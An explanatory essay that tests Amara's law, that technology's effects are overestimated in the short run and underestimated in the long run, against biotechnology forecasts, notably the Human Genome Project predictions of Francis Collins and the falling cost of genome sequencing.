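# Amara's Law in Biotechnology: Are Hopes Too High in the Short Run and Too Low in the Long Run?

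## What does Amara's law say, and where did it come from?

Amara's law, as usually worded, says that we "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but "underestimate the effect in the long run". It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American engineer and forecaster who was for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group in California. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* remarks that anyone who spends time around technologists has heard it. Biologists use it too. Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, has invoked a version of it as the "First Law of Technology". The law is comforting to a field whose cures so often arrive late, which is a good reason to check it against dated forecasts.

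Electricity is a favourite example of the law. As the science writer Matt Ridley recounts in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, inventors had light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors working well by 1885, but electric power did not transform factories until the early decades of the twentieth century. An enthusiast in 1885 who expected electric factories within five years would have been wrong, as would a sceptic in 1895 who thought electricity was useful only for lighting. Ridley's example of steam fits the law less neatly. In 1791 the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin wrote of steam driving barges, cars and flying chariots. Interest in steam locomotion had faded by 1814, when George Stephenson was assembling an early locomotive. Railways followed, but steam-powered flying chariots did not. Some expectations are too high even in the long run, and people who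 collect examples of the law tend to leave these out.

### Roy Amara and the origin of the saying

Amara came to forecasting from computing. According to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the Institute for the Future, he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952 and worked on ERMA, an early computer for bank accounting. Over 18 years he directed research on interactive computing and decision analysis, and he worked with Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, on the proposals that led to Engelbart's own laboratory. He left in 1970 to run the Institute for the Future, where he started its Ten-Year Forecast, and in 1977 he led one of the first studies of the possible effects of climate change. In 1988 he co-wrote a book on the future of American health care. A few months before his death, he and the obituary's writer discussed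 synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, over lunch and agreed that it would probably have a profound impact.

Where Amara first wrote the sentence is unknown. Reference works usually date it to 1978, and Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* gives the same year without citing a source. He wrote or co-wrote at least five papers and talks for the institute that year, including one on the social impact of computers and another titled *Planning, Futures and the Skeptics*. The remark would have fit in either, but no one has yet found a printed text by Amara that contains it, from that year or any other.

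The best testimony comes from Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Ridley printed his account beneath the column. Saffo wrote that Amara had voiced the idea long before they met, and that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. He was certain that he had the saying in his own research journals from the mid-1980s, though he conceded that a private journal is not a publication. If the report dates from the 1960s, the saying comes from Amara's time at the Stanford Research Institute, not the Institute for the Future. Saffo also recalled that Amara never named the law, thought of it as an observation or rule of thumb, and was always a little uncomfortable when others attached his name to it.

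The public record starts late, with the name in circulation by 20 August 2000. On that day *RE: Reintroduction* (altamira, 2000), a message to an online mailing list, quoted today's wording from a text about the internet whose writer called Amara a colleague. The same exchange contained a second wording, which was about how people react to change in general and did not mention technology. In June 2001 Richard Dalton of the institute wrote to a newsletter that had credited the saying to Saffo. Dalton explained that it was really "Amara's Law", though the institute's own people disagreed about the exact words. *Amara's law* (Atkins, 2001) passed the letter on to another list. Even Amara's colleagues seem to have had no printed original to settle the wording.

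The idea is older than the name "Amara's law", and perhaps older than Amara's use of it. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the US Defense Department's programme of computing research in the early 1960s, published a similar claim in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called it "a modern maxim", so he presumably got it from someone else. Licklider's office helped to fund Engelbart, on whose proposals Amara worked, so Amara could have learned the maxim through that connection, though there is no evidence that he did.

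Saffo finds vaguer forms of the idea as far back as the early 1900s. He also points to Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations*, from the early 1960s, became a standard work on how new products and practices spread. He credits Amara with the crisp wording and the explicit link to business forecasting. That seems fair, and the many earlier versions of the idea help explain why people keep attributing the sentence to others, including Arthur C. Clarke.

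The versions differ in ways that affect how they can be checked. Amara's gives no time spans. Licklider contrasted one year with five or ten. Bill Gates, in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, contrasted two years with ten, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Ridley thinks that people expect too much of an innovation's first ten years and too little of its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Ten years is therefore the long run for Gates and the short run for Ridley, so a disappointing decade would count against Gates's version and in favour of Ridley's. This matters for medicines because a new drug can easily take ten years to get from its first trial to the pharmacy. The versions also differ in subject. Licklider's is about what people can do, while Amara's is about the effect of a technology, and a laboratory may do something remarkable many years before it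 affects anyone's health.

### The law and the hype cycle

Amara's law and the "hype cycle" are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each, but writers often treat them as one idea. For example, the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, has published a description of the hype cycle as "a visual depiction of Amara's Law in modern times".

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner, introduced the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time, in 1995. The cycle starts with a breakthrough, and publicity raises expectations to a peak, often before there is anything to buy. Early products then disappoint, and expectations fall into what Gartner calls the "trough of disillusionment". The surviving companies release second and third versions, customers gradually learn what the technology is good for, and expectations rise again to a plateau, where mainstream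 use takes off. Researchers dispute how many technologies follow this pattern.

That curve doesn't show outcomes, so an analyst could draw one from newspaper headlines alone without learning whether any forecast came true. To check Amara's law, the analyst needs a forecast for a given date, a record of what had happened by then, and the forecast's horizon, which is the time between when it was made and the date it is about.

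Amara's law and the hype cycle can each hold without the other. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Saffo (2008) traced the double error to the shape of growth: people expect change to follow a straight line, while new technologies follow S-curves, which start slowly, speed up and eventually level off. If he is right, forecasts can be too high at first and too low later even if expectations never peak or slump. Conversely, a technology could win enormous publicity, lose it, recover a modest following and never match even the gloomier forecasts. Its expectations would follow the hype cycle, but the second half of Amara's law would be false of it. The hype cycle is usually drawn with its plateau well below its peak, so the curve alone is no evidence that anyone underestimated the technology.

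Ridley's column shows how easily the two are confused. It cites the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Ridley treats this as the kind of remark people make after the first excitement has subsided and before the second wave, but internet shares did not peak until March 2000. More importantly, Krugman was looking only seven years ahead and his forecast was much too low, whereas by Ridley's reckoning a seven-year forecast should be too high. The example fits the law if the years are counted from the invention, since the internet was decades old by 2005, but counts against it if they are counted from the forecast. Counting from a published forecast is easier, because an invention often has more than one possible date.

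### Genes, treatments and the route to patients

DNA is the long molecule in which cells store hereditary information. It is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, and their order carries the information. A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a working molecule, usually a protein. The genome is an organism's complete DNA, which in humans has about three billion letters and includes roughly 20,000 genes for proteins. A change to a single letter can cause disease. In the most common form of sickle cell disease, a patient inherits the same one-letter change from both parents in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which makes red cells stiff and misshapen.

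Sequencing reads DNA. It can find the single-letter mutation that causes sickle cell disease but can't correct it. Synthesis writes DNA. Chemists build short strands from individual letters and join them into longer ones, and genome synthesis does this for a whole genome or a large part of one. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, most often with CRISPR tools. In the basic version, a short guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA, and the cell's own repair machinery alters the letters around the cut. Gene therapy adds, replaces or silences genes in a patient's cells, often using a disabled virus to carry in a working copy. With both editing and gene therapy, doctors can treat cells outside the body (ex vivo) and inspect them before returning them, or send the treatment into the body (in vivo), where it has to reach the right tissue.

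A research laboratory can buy a sequencing machine as soon as somebody sells one. A treatment has much further to go. After experiments in cells and animals, its developers test it on people, normally in three phases:

- Phase 1, usually with a few dozen people, looks for safety problems and a tolerable dose.
- Phase 2, with up to a few hundred patients, gives the first real evidence of whether the treatment works.
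- Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Rare genetic diseases have so few patients that developers often merge trial phases and enrol a few dozen people in all. The developer then applies for approval to sell the treatment from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which weighs the benefits against the risks. An insurer or national health service decides separately whether to pay for it, which is called reimbursement. Some gene therapies cost more than a million dollars per patient, so an approved treatment may go almost unused if it isn't reimbursed.

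Each of these steps has its own obstacles, so a technology can be early on one and late on another. Technical capability, meaning what the technology can do in the laboratory, improves quickly when the main problem is cost or engineering. The date of the first approved product depends on how the disease responds and how long a trial must run before the results are clear. Adoption, meaning how many people use the product, depends on price, payers and whether hospitals have the staff to deliver it. The effect on health or the economy depends on all of these factors and on how common the disease is. The cost of sequencing a genome can fall faster than every forecast in the same years that forecasts of new cures fail, because identifying a genetic error does not provide a way to correct it. A gene therapy for a rare disease can be approved on schedule and cure most of the people who receive it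 without changing a country's death rate.

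## How can the law be tested, and why might it be true?

Amara's law becomes testable when an analyst restates it as a claim about errors. Suppose someone forecasts today how much a technology will have achieved in h years' time. Call that forecast F(h), and call what actually happens A(h). The error is then

E(h) = F(h) − A(h)

The error is positive when a forecast was too high and negative when it was too low. If the law holds, E(h) is positive at short horizons, negative at long ones, and zero at some horizon in between, called the crossover. Amara said that we "tend to" make these mistakes, so the law is about the average error over many forecasts, and no single forecast can confirm or refute it.

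Many forecasts give a date instead of an amount, such as a cure by 2010. The analyst can subtract the forecast date from the real one, so that a late arrival again counts as a positive error. Events that still haven't happened are harder to score. If someone promised a cure by 2010 and there is none in 2026, the cure is at least 16 years late, but the final delay is unknown. An analyst who drops such cases leaves out some of the worst overestimates.

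### What to settle before scoring a forecast

The analyst has to decide whose forecasts to collect, because company founders, laboratory scientists, regulators and patients can expect very different things of the same technology in the same year. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, and argued that expectations vary with how closely someone is involved in the research. They also noted that people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened later, which is a good reason to use only dated forecasts and ignore what people remember expecting.

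The analyst also has to choose one of four measures: technical capability, the date of the first approved or sold product, adoption, or the effect on health or the economy. The forecast and the outcome have to be on the same measure, so a fall in the price of sequencing doesn't show whether an old forecast of cures was right.

It is useful to record how old the technology was when a forecast was made, as well as the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast made in the year of a discovery may go wrong in a different way from one made two decades later, after the first disappointments.

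Licklider, Gates and Ridley each put the boundary between the short run and the long run in a different place, and an analyst who chooses one after seeing the results can make almost any record fit the law. The simplest solution is to draw no boundary and report the average error at one, two, five, ten, fifteen, twenty and twenty-five years. Readers can then see whether and where the error changes sign, and check each version of the saying separately.

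### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical treatment, and score its use from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every patient its developers had in mind receives it. A forecaster expects use to rise by 2.5 points a year until it reaches 100 in year 40. Actual use follows the logistic function, the usual formula for an S-curve:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.3(t − 20)))

Here t is the number of years since the forecast, or the horizon. The 100 is the ceiling, and the 20 is the midpoint, the year when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The 0.3 sets the pace of growth, which is about 35% a year in the early years. The last two columns of the table each change one number in the formula.

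| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome with midpoint at year 30 | Outcome with ceiling of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 18.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 81.8 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 75 | 95.3 | 50 | 28.6 |
| 40 | 100 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 29.9 |

With the original outcome, the law holds. The forecast is about eleven times too high at year 5, exactly right at year 20, and 20 points too low at year 30. By year 40 forecast and outcome agree again, so the underestimate lasts about two decades, and an analyst who checked only at year 40 would miss it.

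If the treatment takes off ten years later, the outcome never overtakes the forecast, so the underestimate disappears. The forecast is still 25 points too high at year 30, and the gap is smallest between years 37 and 38, at about three points. A delay of only five years moves the crossover from year 20 to between years 27 and 28. With the ceiling cut to 30, the forecast gets steadily worse as the horizon lengthens and ends up 70 points too high.

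The forecaster's optimism also matters. Against the original outcome, a forecast of one point a year would have been too low from about year 14 onward, while a forecast of five points a year would have been too high at every horizon in the table.

All three outcomes are S-curves. Saffo's explanation, that people expect straight lines while technologies follow S-curves, therefore needs two more conditions. The technology has to take off soon enough and reach a high enough ceiling, compared with what the forecaster expected.

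A forecaster can't usually tell from early figures whether those conditions will hold. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using "sigmoid" as another name for an S-curve. Logistic growth obeys the equation y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the current level, y′ its rate of growth, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, and growth is practically exponential whatever the ceiling. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k but almost no information about L. For some S-curves, even perfect data would not help. The paper shows a family of curves whose ceilings differ tenfold. Each is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, so measurements taken before any of them reached that point could not tell them apart.

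They also note that the first people to adopt a technology may behave differently from the majority who come later. If so, early adoption figures contain no information about when the majority will join or how large it will be. The first patients to travel to a specialist hospital for an expensive gene therapy could be just as poor a guide to later patients.

Forecasters who know about S-curves tend to put the midpoint too close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since announced an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a paper from July 2020 that used S-curves to predict 14.12 million coronavirus infections worldwide. By September 2021 the real number was at least ten times as high. Errors like these can make even short-term forecasts too low,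 the opposite of what Amara's law predicts.

### When the short run never ends

A defender of the law can explain away any disappointment by saying that the short run isn't over yet. If a treatment fails to arrive in ten years, the defender can count that as confirming the first half of the law. If it still hasn't arrived after thirty, the defender can say that the long run hasn't begun and count the delay as further confirmation. If it does arrive, the defender can count that as confirming the second half. No outcome would then count against the law. In the worked example, use stands at 4.7 in year 10 of the original case and in year 20 of the delayed one, so an observer with only that figure could not tell whether the forecast would soon become too low or stay too high for good.

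The economist Shane Greenstein comes close to this way of arguing in his 2026 column *Amara's Law* for Digitopoly. He writes that when a technology disappoints early on, the result is "not failure, just a delay due to friction". That is true of his examples, which include digital music and the commercial internet, because both eventually came into wide use. But a technology that had failed for good would look much the same for years, and Greenstein's description ignores that possibility.

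The law's claim that people underestimate technology in the long run is also hard to disprove. Almost every successful technology had a sceptic who underestimated it, so anyone who picks the sceptic after seeing the outcome can find support for the claim. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the forecasters before looking at the outcomes, and by setting a year after which a product that hasn't arrived counts as a failure.

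Ridley's forecast about self-driving cars is easier to test because it gives dates. He predicted that ten years after his column there would be many reports that the cars had fallen short and that there were more jobs for drivers than ever. Ten years after that, he expected the pessimism to look foolish as the cars began "popping up everywhere". He would be wrong if driverless cars put most drivers out of work within the first decade, or if they were still rare after the second. The forecast would be even easier to test if it gave a number instead of "everywhere".

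Some versions of the saying are harder to refute than others. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) wrote of biotechnology that we overestimate what technologies can do in the short term, and that in the longer term we "tend to get it wrong altogether", with an occasional complete surprise. Because this allows long-run errors in either direction, a technology that kept disappointing for forty years would count against Amara's version but not Brown's, which is less informative as a result.

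### Why forecasts might err in this way

Greenstein's explanation of the law is economic. Engineers design a product in a setting where the problem is well defined and everyone wants the same thing. The product must then work in organisations with procurement rules, incompatible equipment, untrained staff and departments with different priorities. Accuracy alone was not enough to sell VideaHealth's software, which finds cavities in dental X-rays. The company won dentists over after learning that they liked coloured overlays on the images. Dentists could show the overlays to patients, many of whom would otherwise leave a diagnosed cavity unfilled.

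In this account, people overcome the frictions in the long run and then find unplanned uses that build on one another. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over the internet, but at first there were no licences or payment systems for online music. Record companies were in court and their revenues were falling, so observers could reasonably have thought the technology's importance was exaggerated. Over the next two decades, licensing deals, smartphones and subscriptions changed how people make, sell and listen to music. Greenstein traces both errors to the habit of looking at the technology and neglecting the economic system around it.

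The friction explanation suits medicine well, since trials, approval and reimbursement all stand between a working treatment and the patients who need it. The compounding explanation is less secure. Greenstein illustrates it with technologies that everyone already knew to be successes, and unforeseen effects may turn out smaller or larger than people hoped. Compounding also depends on cheap experiments. A software company can test a new feature on its customers next month, whereas a drug developer that changes its product will usually need new trials.

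#### Straight-line thinking

Psychologists have found that people badly underestimate exponential growth. In a typical experiment, volunteers see a growing series and estimate its value some years later. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) describes their answers with a simple model, in which people continue a series that multiplies by e^b at each step as though it multiplied by αe^(βb). Correct estimates would give α and β both equal to 1. In earlier work by Wagenaar and another colleague, α was usually close to 1, but β was only about 0.20 when people saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

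One of their series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for 1971 to 1975, and the correct value for 1980 is 22,026. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would estimate about 400.

More data doesn't seem to help people predict exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Awareness of the problem doesn't seem to help either. During the coronavirus pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news, the volunteers in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* still greatly underestimated it, especially when the graph had a linear scale.

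Inverting the series improves people's forecasts. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht falling series to continue, the middle-ranking students' β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about right. In biotechnology, people may well forecast the falling price of sequencing a genome better than the rising number of genomes sequenced, even though the two series partly describe the same change.

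Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) reproduced both errors in Amara's law on a small scale in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In March 2020 they asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. But the participants were estimating the recent past and could start the line anywhere, whereas a forecaster who knows today's figure has to start from it.

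One way to make a straight-line forecast is to extend the current rate of growth, but this does not produce Amara's pair of errors, too high in the short run and too low in the long run. While growth is accelerating, the line lies below the curve, so the forecast is too low from the start. In the worked example, someone who extended the rate of year 10 would predict 18 points for year 20, when the outcome is 50. After the midpoint, growth slows and the same method gives forecasts that are too high. Someone who extended the rate of year 20 would predict 87.5 points for year 25, when the outcome is 81.8.

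To make early forecasts that are too high, the forecaster has to imagine a destination, such as use by every patient in year 40, and assume steady progress towards it. So exponential growth bias can explain forecasts that are too low, but the early optimism needs another explanation. The bias also stops being relevant at some point, because nearly all real growth has limits, as Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth*, and a logistic model may fit better than an exponential one over the long run.

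#### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is a likely source of that early optimism. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, defines it as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. They focused on their plans and found reasons to treat past delays as irrelevant. People did not show the same bias when predicting how long someone else would take, so outside observers may make better forecasts than developers.

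Clinical researchers make the same mistake about their own trials. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the scientists in charge of newly registered trials and compared their answers with what happened:

| Event | Average forecast probability | How often it happened | Trials scored |
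|---|---|---|---|
| Trial closed by its planned date | 72.2% | 13.4% | 536 |
| Trial recruited its planned number of patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 281 |
| Main result was statistically significant in the treatment's favour | 59.6% | 43.3% | 104 |

The investigators predicted timing much less accurately than someone who answered 50% for every trial would have. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and their trials may have been unusually prone to delay, since 27.3% of comparable trials in the public registry closed on time. Even so, a forecast of 72% is far too high.

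Patient recruitment is such a familiar problem that researchers joke about it. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes two of these jokes. Muench's Third Law is that one should divide the number of patients promised for a study by at least ten. Lasagna's Law is that the supply of suitable patients falls sharply when a trial begins and recovers when it ends.

This is the best evidence for the first half of the law, and it comes from medicine, but it doesn't support the second half. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as the students expected. If a twenty-year programme overran in the same proportion, it would take almost 33 years. The twenty-year forecast would then still be too optimistic, whereas the law predicts that long-run forecasts are too pessimistic. Measured delays in drug development can help test whether the overrun grows with the length of the project.

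#### Rewards for promising much

Forecasters may also exaggerate to win support. Sociologists who study expectations see promises as a way to raise money and recruit allies. Brown argues that the promoters of a new field will "almost necessarily" overstate its promise, since a modest forecast would not attract enough interest to get the work started. In Brown's research on xenotransplantation, a member of the British body that oversaw the field recalled that a prominent scientist had raised unrealistic expectations by talking of clinical trials almost at once. The drug company Novartis, in this member's view, believed the scientist, and it later withdrew its funding. Exaggeration also hurts patients. A man in a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease suggested that researchers should keep their breakthroughs out of the general press until the public was 12 to 18 months from being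 able to use them.

Some statistical evidence suggests that promotional language is rewarded. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "revolutionary" and "unique" in more than 11,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. After they adjusted for applicants' publications and previous success, the estimated chance of a grant from the foundation was 14% for applications with the fewest promotional words and 22% for those with the most. Such words have also become more common in funded proposals at the National Institutes of Health, rising from about 6,000 per million words in 1985 to 13,000 by 2020 (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*).

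These studies don't prove that exaggeration wins grants. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, so some applicants who called their ideas novel were right. A proposal can also use many promotional words without making any dated forecast that could turn out wrong.

Incentives could also contribute to the second half of the law, though the evidence is thinner. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that technological promises may take decades to come true, and that the lag between investment and result can produce cycles of hype and disappointment. Brown describes how, after a collapse, a promise's supporters move to newer fields that haven't yet disappointed anyone. Forecasts for the abandoned field might then be too low because its advocates have left. If this is the main cause of underestimates, they should be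 concentrated in forecasts made during a slump, whatever their horizon, and the bold long-range forecasts from a technology's first years should still be too high. This pattern would differ from the one in the worked example, and an analyst could tell them apart by recording the technology's age alongside each forecast.

### Are forecasts about right at fifteen years?

Ridley's guess that the crossover comes at fifteen years is valuable because it gives a number, but his own main example doesn't fit it. He treats William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a world of linked computers, as an early forecast of the internet. He says the forecast looked a bit overrated fifteen years later, when the dotcom bubble burst, but by his rule it should have looked about right. In the worked example, too, the forecast for year 15 is twice the outcome. A crossover at fifteen years is possible,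 but it requires a faster technology or a less excited forecaster than the example assumes.

To support the guess, an analyst would need forecasts for many technologies, all made at about the same stage of development, with horizons on both sides of fifteen years. If the guess is right, the average error should be clearly positive at ten years, close to zero at fifteen and clearly negative at twenty. The analyst should also report the typical size of the errors, because large errors in opposite directions can average to zero even when the individual forecasts are far off.

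The collection has to include technologies that failed, which old forecast records may omit, because leaving them out can change the result. In the worked example, suppose that half of the technologies follow the original outcome, the other half stall at a ceiling of 30, and the forecaster makes the same forecast for all of them. The average outcome is then 32.5 at year 20, 53 at year 25 and 62 at year 30, against forecasts of 50, 62.5 and 75. On average the forecasts are too high at every horizon, even though half of the technologies fit Amara's law. About two-thirds of them would have to succeed before the average forecast became too low at any point.

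Economists have built records of this kind for economic growth, and they have not found Amara's pattern. Growth forecasts for a large group of countries, at horizons of up to 20 years, were widely optimistic when compared with outcomes, according to a comparison described in an article published by the IMF (2015). The World Economic Forum's *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (2020) cites studies of government forecasts up to three years ahead in which the optimism grew with the horizon, and adds that studies of ten-year forecasts are scarce. These results show that people can be too hopeful about the long run as well, although forecasting a country's growth differs from forecasting a new technology, and growth forecasters are often governments with budgets to justify.

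Halperin and Mazlish examined survey forecasts of the economy from 89 countries and found that forecasters responded to news by revising their forecasts too little at horizons of a year or less and too much at horizons of two years or more. If technologists behave the same way, their long-range forecasts will be too high after a breakthrough and too low after a setback, and the year someone made a forecast could matter more than its horizon.

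Much of the work on technology measures something slightly different from what a test of Ridley's guess requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested two formulas for predicting falling costs. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and under Wright's law, it falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The study averaged the squared errors at each horizon, which shows how large the errors were but not whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and a test of Amara's law depends on that direction. The two formulas also usually erred in the same direction for the same technology, so a hundred forecasts about one technology provide much less evidence than one forecast about each of a hundred technologies. The study also had few forecasts at the longest horizons.

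That shortage is hard to remedy, because analysts can score a twenty-year forecast in 2026 only if it was made in 2006 or earlier, before anyone had edited a genome with CRISPR. The forecasts that accompanied the Human Genome Project are old enough to score.

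## Did the Human Genome Project follow the pattern?

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to need 15 years and $3 billion in US funding to read a representative copy of human DNA. They finished in 2003, after about 13 years, and the US share came to about $2.7 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The 15-year forecast was slightly too pessimistic, the opposite of the planning fallacy. Forecasts of how the genome would help patients turned out differently. Many of the best known came from Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI from 1993 to 2008.

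### What Clinton and Collins promised

On 26 June 2000, scientists presented a working draft of the genome at the White House. President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, predicted that genome science would transform how doctors diagnose, prevent and treat "most, if not all, human diseases". He said doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by targeting their genetic causes. He thought it conceivable that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation.

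None of these claims has a date, so strictly speaking none has failed, although 26 years later doctors still can't cure Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. Clinton did give one deadline, promising an almost error-free sequence before the 50th anniversary, in April 2003, of the discovery of DNA's double helix. The scientists met it with days to spare.

At a White House (2000) press briefing the same morning, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would start. Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, replied that nobody could predict which diseases would come first, and that the ones people cared about most might take longer. But Collins said that within ten years people would be able to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. "Perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" they would see "a complete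 transformation in therapeutic medicine". "Another" could mean as late as 2030, but he went on to describe the therapies of "15 or 20 years from now", which means 2015 to 2020.

A year earlier, in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) had been more specific, imagining a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48, gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. A week later he learns that his risk is 0.4 times the average for prostate cancer and 0.3 times for Alzheimer's disease, but 2.5 times for heart disease, 4 times for colon cancer and 6 times for lung cancer. His doctor brings his heart risk back to normal with drugs chosen to suit his genes, and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45. The lung cancer result persuades John to join a support group and give up smoking.

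Collins also put six shorter predictions for 2010 on a slide:

- Predictive genetic tests will be available for a dozen conditions.
- Doctors will be able to reduce the risk of several of these.
- Many primary-care doctors will begin to practise genetic medicine.
- Preimplantation diagnosis, the genetic testing of IVF embryos, will be widely available and its limits fiercely debated.
- The United States will have a ban on genetic discrimination.
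- Access to genetic medicine will remain unequal, especially in the developing world.

### Opposite verdicts on 2010

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) judged that the six predictions for 2010 on his slide had all come true "with some caveats". That is fair for most of them. For example, Congress had passed a law in 2008 against genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment.

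The third prediction is the weakest. In 2021 the biotechnology magazine GEN asked several experts to look back at Collins's forecasts. Laura Hercher, a specialist in genetic counselling, said doctors' education in genetics was still "well short of the goal". She pointed to a study in which a substantial number of women had both breasts removed after a test found a variant of unknown significance in a breast cancer gene. This suggests that their surgeons had misread the result.

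The slide also made predictions that were easy to fulfil. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian mentioned in their essay *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, from around 2000, that tests for inherited breast and colon cancer were already available. And a prediction that poor countries will have worse access to a new technology is almost certain to come true.

There is some doubt about what was on the list. Collins wrote in April 2010 that he was reproducing it verbatim, but two months later, the slides for *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* listed "reasonably effective" federal legislation against discrimination instead of a ban. GEN also attributes to him a prediction that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010, which the magazine counts as late, but neither version of the list includes it.

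The prediction about John's visit to the doctor held up much less well. By 2010 companies were selling genetic risk tests directly to the public. Collins had taken one and found the results "rather riveting", but he conceded that many of the predictions had little clinical value, because researchers had identified only a small fraction of the inherited risk of common diseases. John's doctor could have treated his cholesterol and told him to stop smoking, just as in 1999, and a genetic test would have added little. Collins wrote that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

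Collins's predictions for about ten years ahead were right on the slide and wrong in the lecture. On the slide he mostly predicted that certain tests and laws would exist, while in the lecture he predicted that ordinary doctors would use the tests and that patients would be healthier as a result. An analyst could therefore judge him well calibrated or far too optimistic, depending on which document they read first.

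Collins explained the disappointment with what he called the First Law of Technology, that we "invariably" overestimate the short-term impact of new technologies and underestimate their longer-term effects. This is a stronger claim than Amara's "tend to", and in 2010 only the first half had any evidence behind it, while the second was another forecast. Later that year, in *A genome story*, Collins restated the law so that it applied to "a truly transformational discovery". This makes it circular, because a discovery counts only if its long-run effects are large, so one that never transforms anything can't be a counterexample.

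### The cost of sequencing a genome

Sequencing technology improved much faster than medicine did. According to Collins, the cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, which means it halved roughly every nine months. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* summarises NHGRI's data from the centres that NHGRI funds. The cost of sequencing a human genome at those centres fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022, when the series ends.

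The cost of sequencing a genome fell unevenly. For several years engineers refined the project's original method. Then machines arrived that could read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and in 2008 alone the cost dropped by at least three-quarters. The decline later slowed. Between late 2015, when NHGRI's figure fell below $1,500, and 2022, the cost halved about once every four years at best.

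NHGRI often compared this record with Moore's law, under which computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. In *More than Moore's Mores* (2018), the historian Joseph November argues that the comparison helped persuade Americans to wait for the medical benefits, because they had already seen computers improve their lives. Since 2015, however, sequencing costs have fallen more slowly than Moore's law would predict, according to NHGRI's figures.

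In April 2010 Collins expected the cost of a genome to drop below $1,000 within three to five years. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, claimed to have reached that price in 2014, which would make him right. NHGRI's figure, which includes labour, equipment and administration, was still just above $4,000 in mid-2015 and did not fall below $1,000 until about 2019. By that measure Collins was roughly four years too hopeful. But GEN reports that around the time of the draft sequence he had predicted the $1,000 genome for 2030, more than a decade later than it arrived by either measure.

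These two forecasts fit Amara's law better than anything else in Collins's record. The five-year forecast was right or a little too high, and the forecast for about thirty years ahead was far too low. But the difference in time horizon may not be the reason, because he made the long forecast before the new machines existed and the short one after he had watched them cut the cost.

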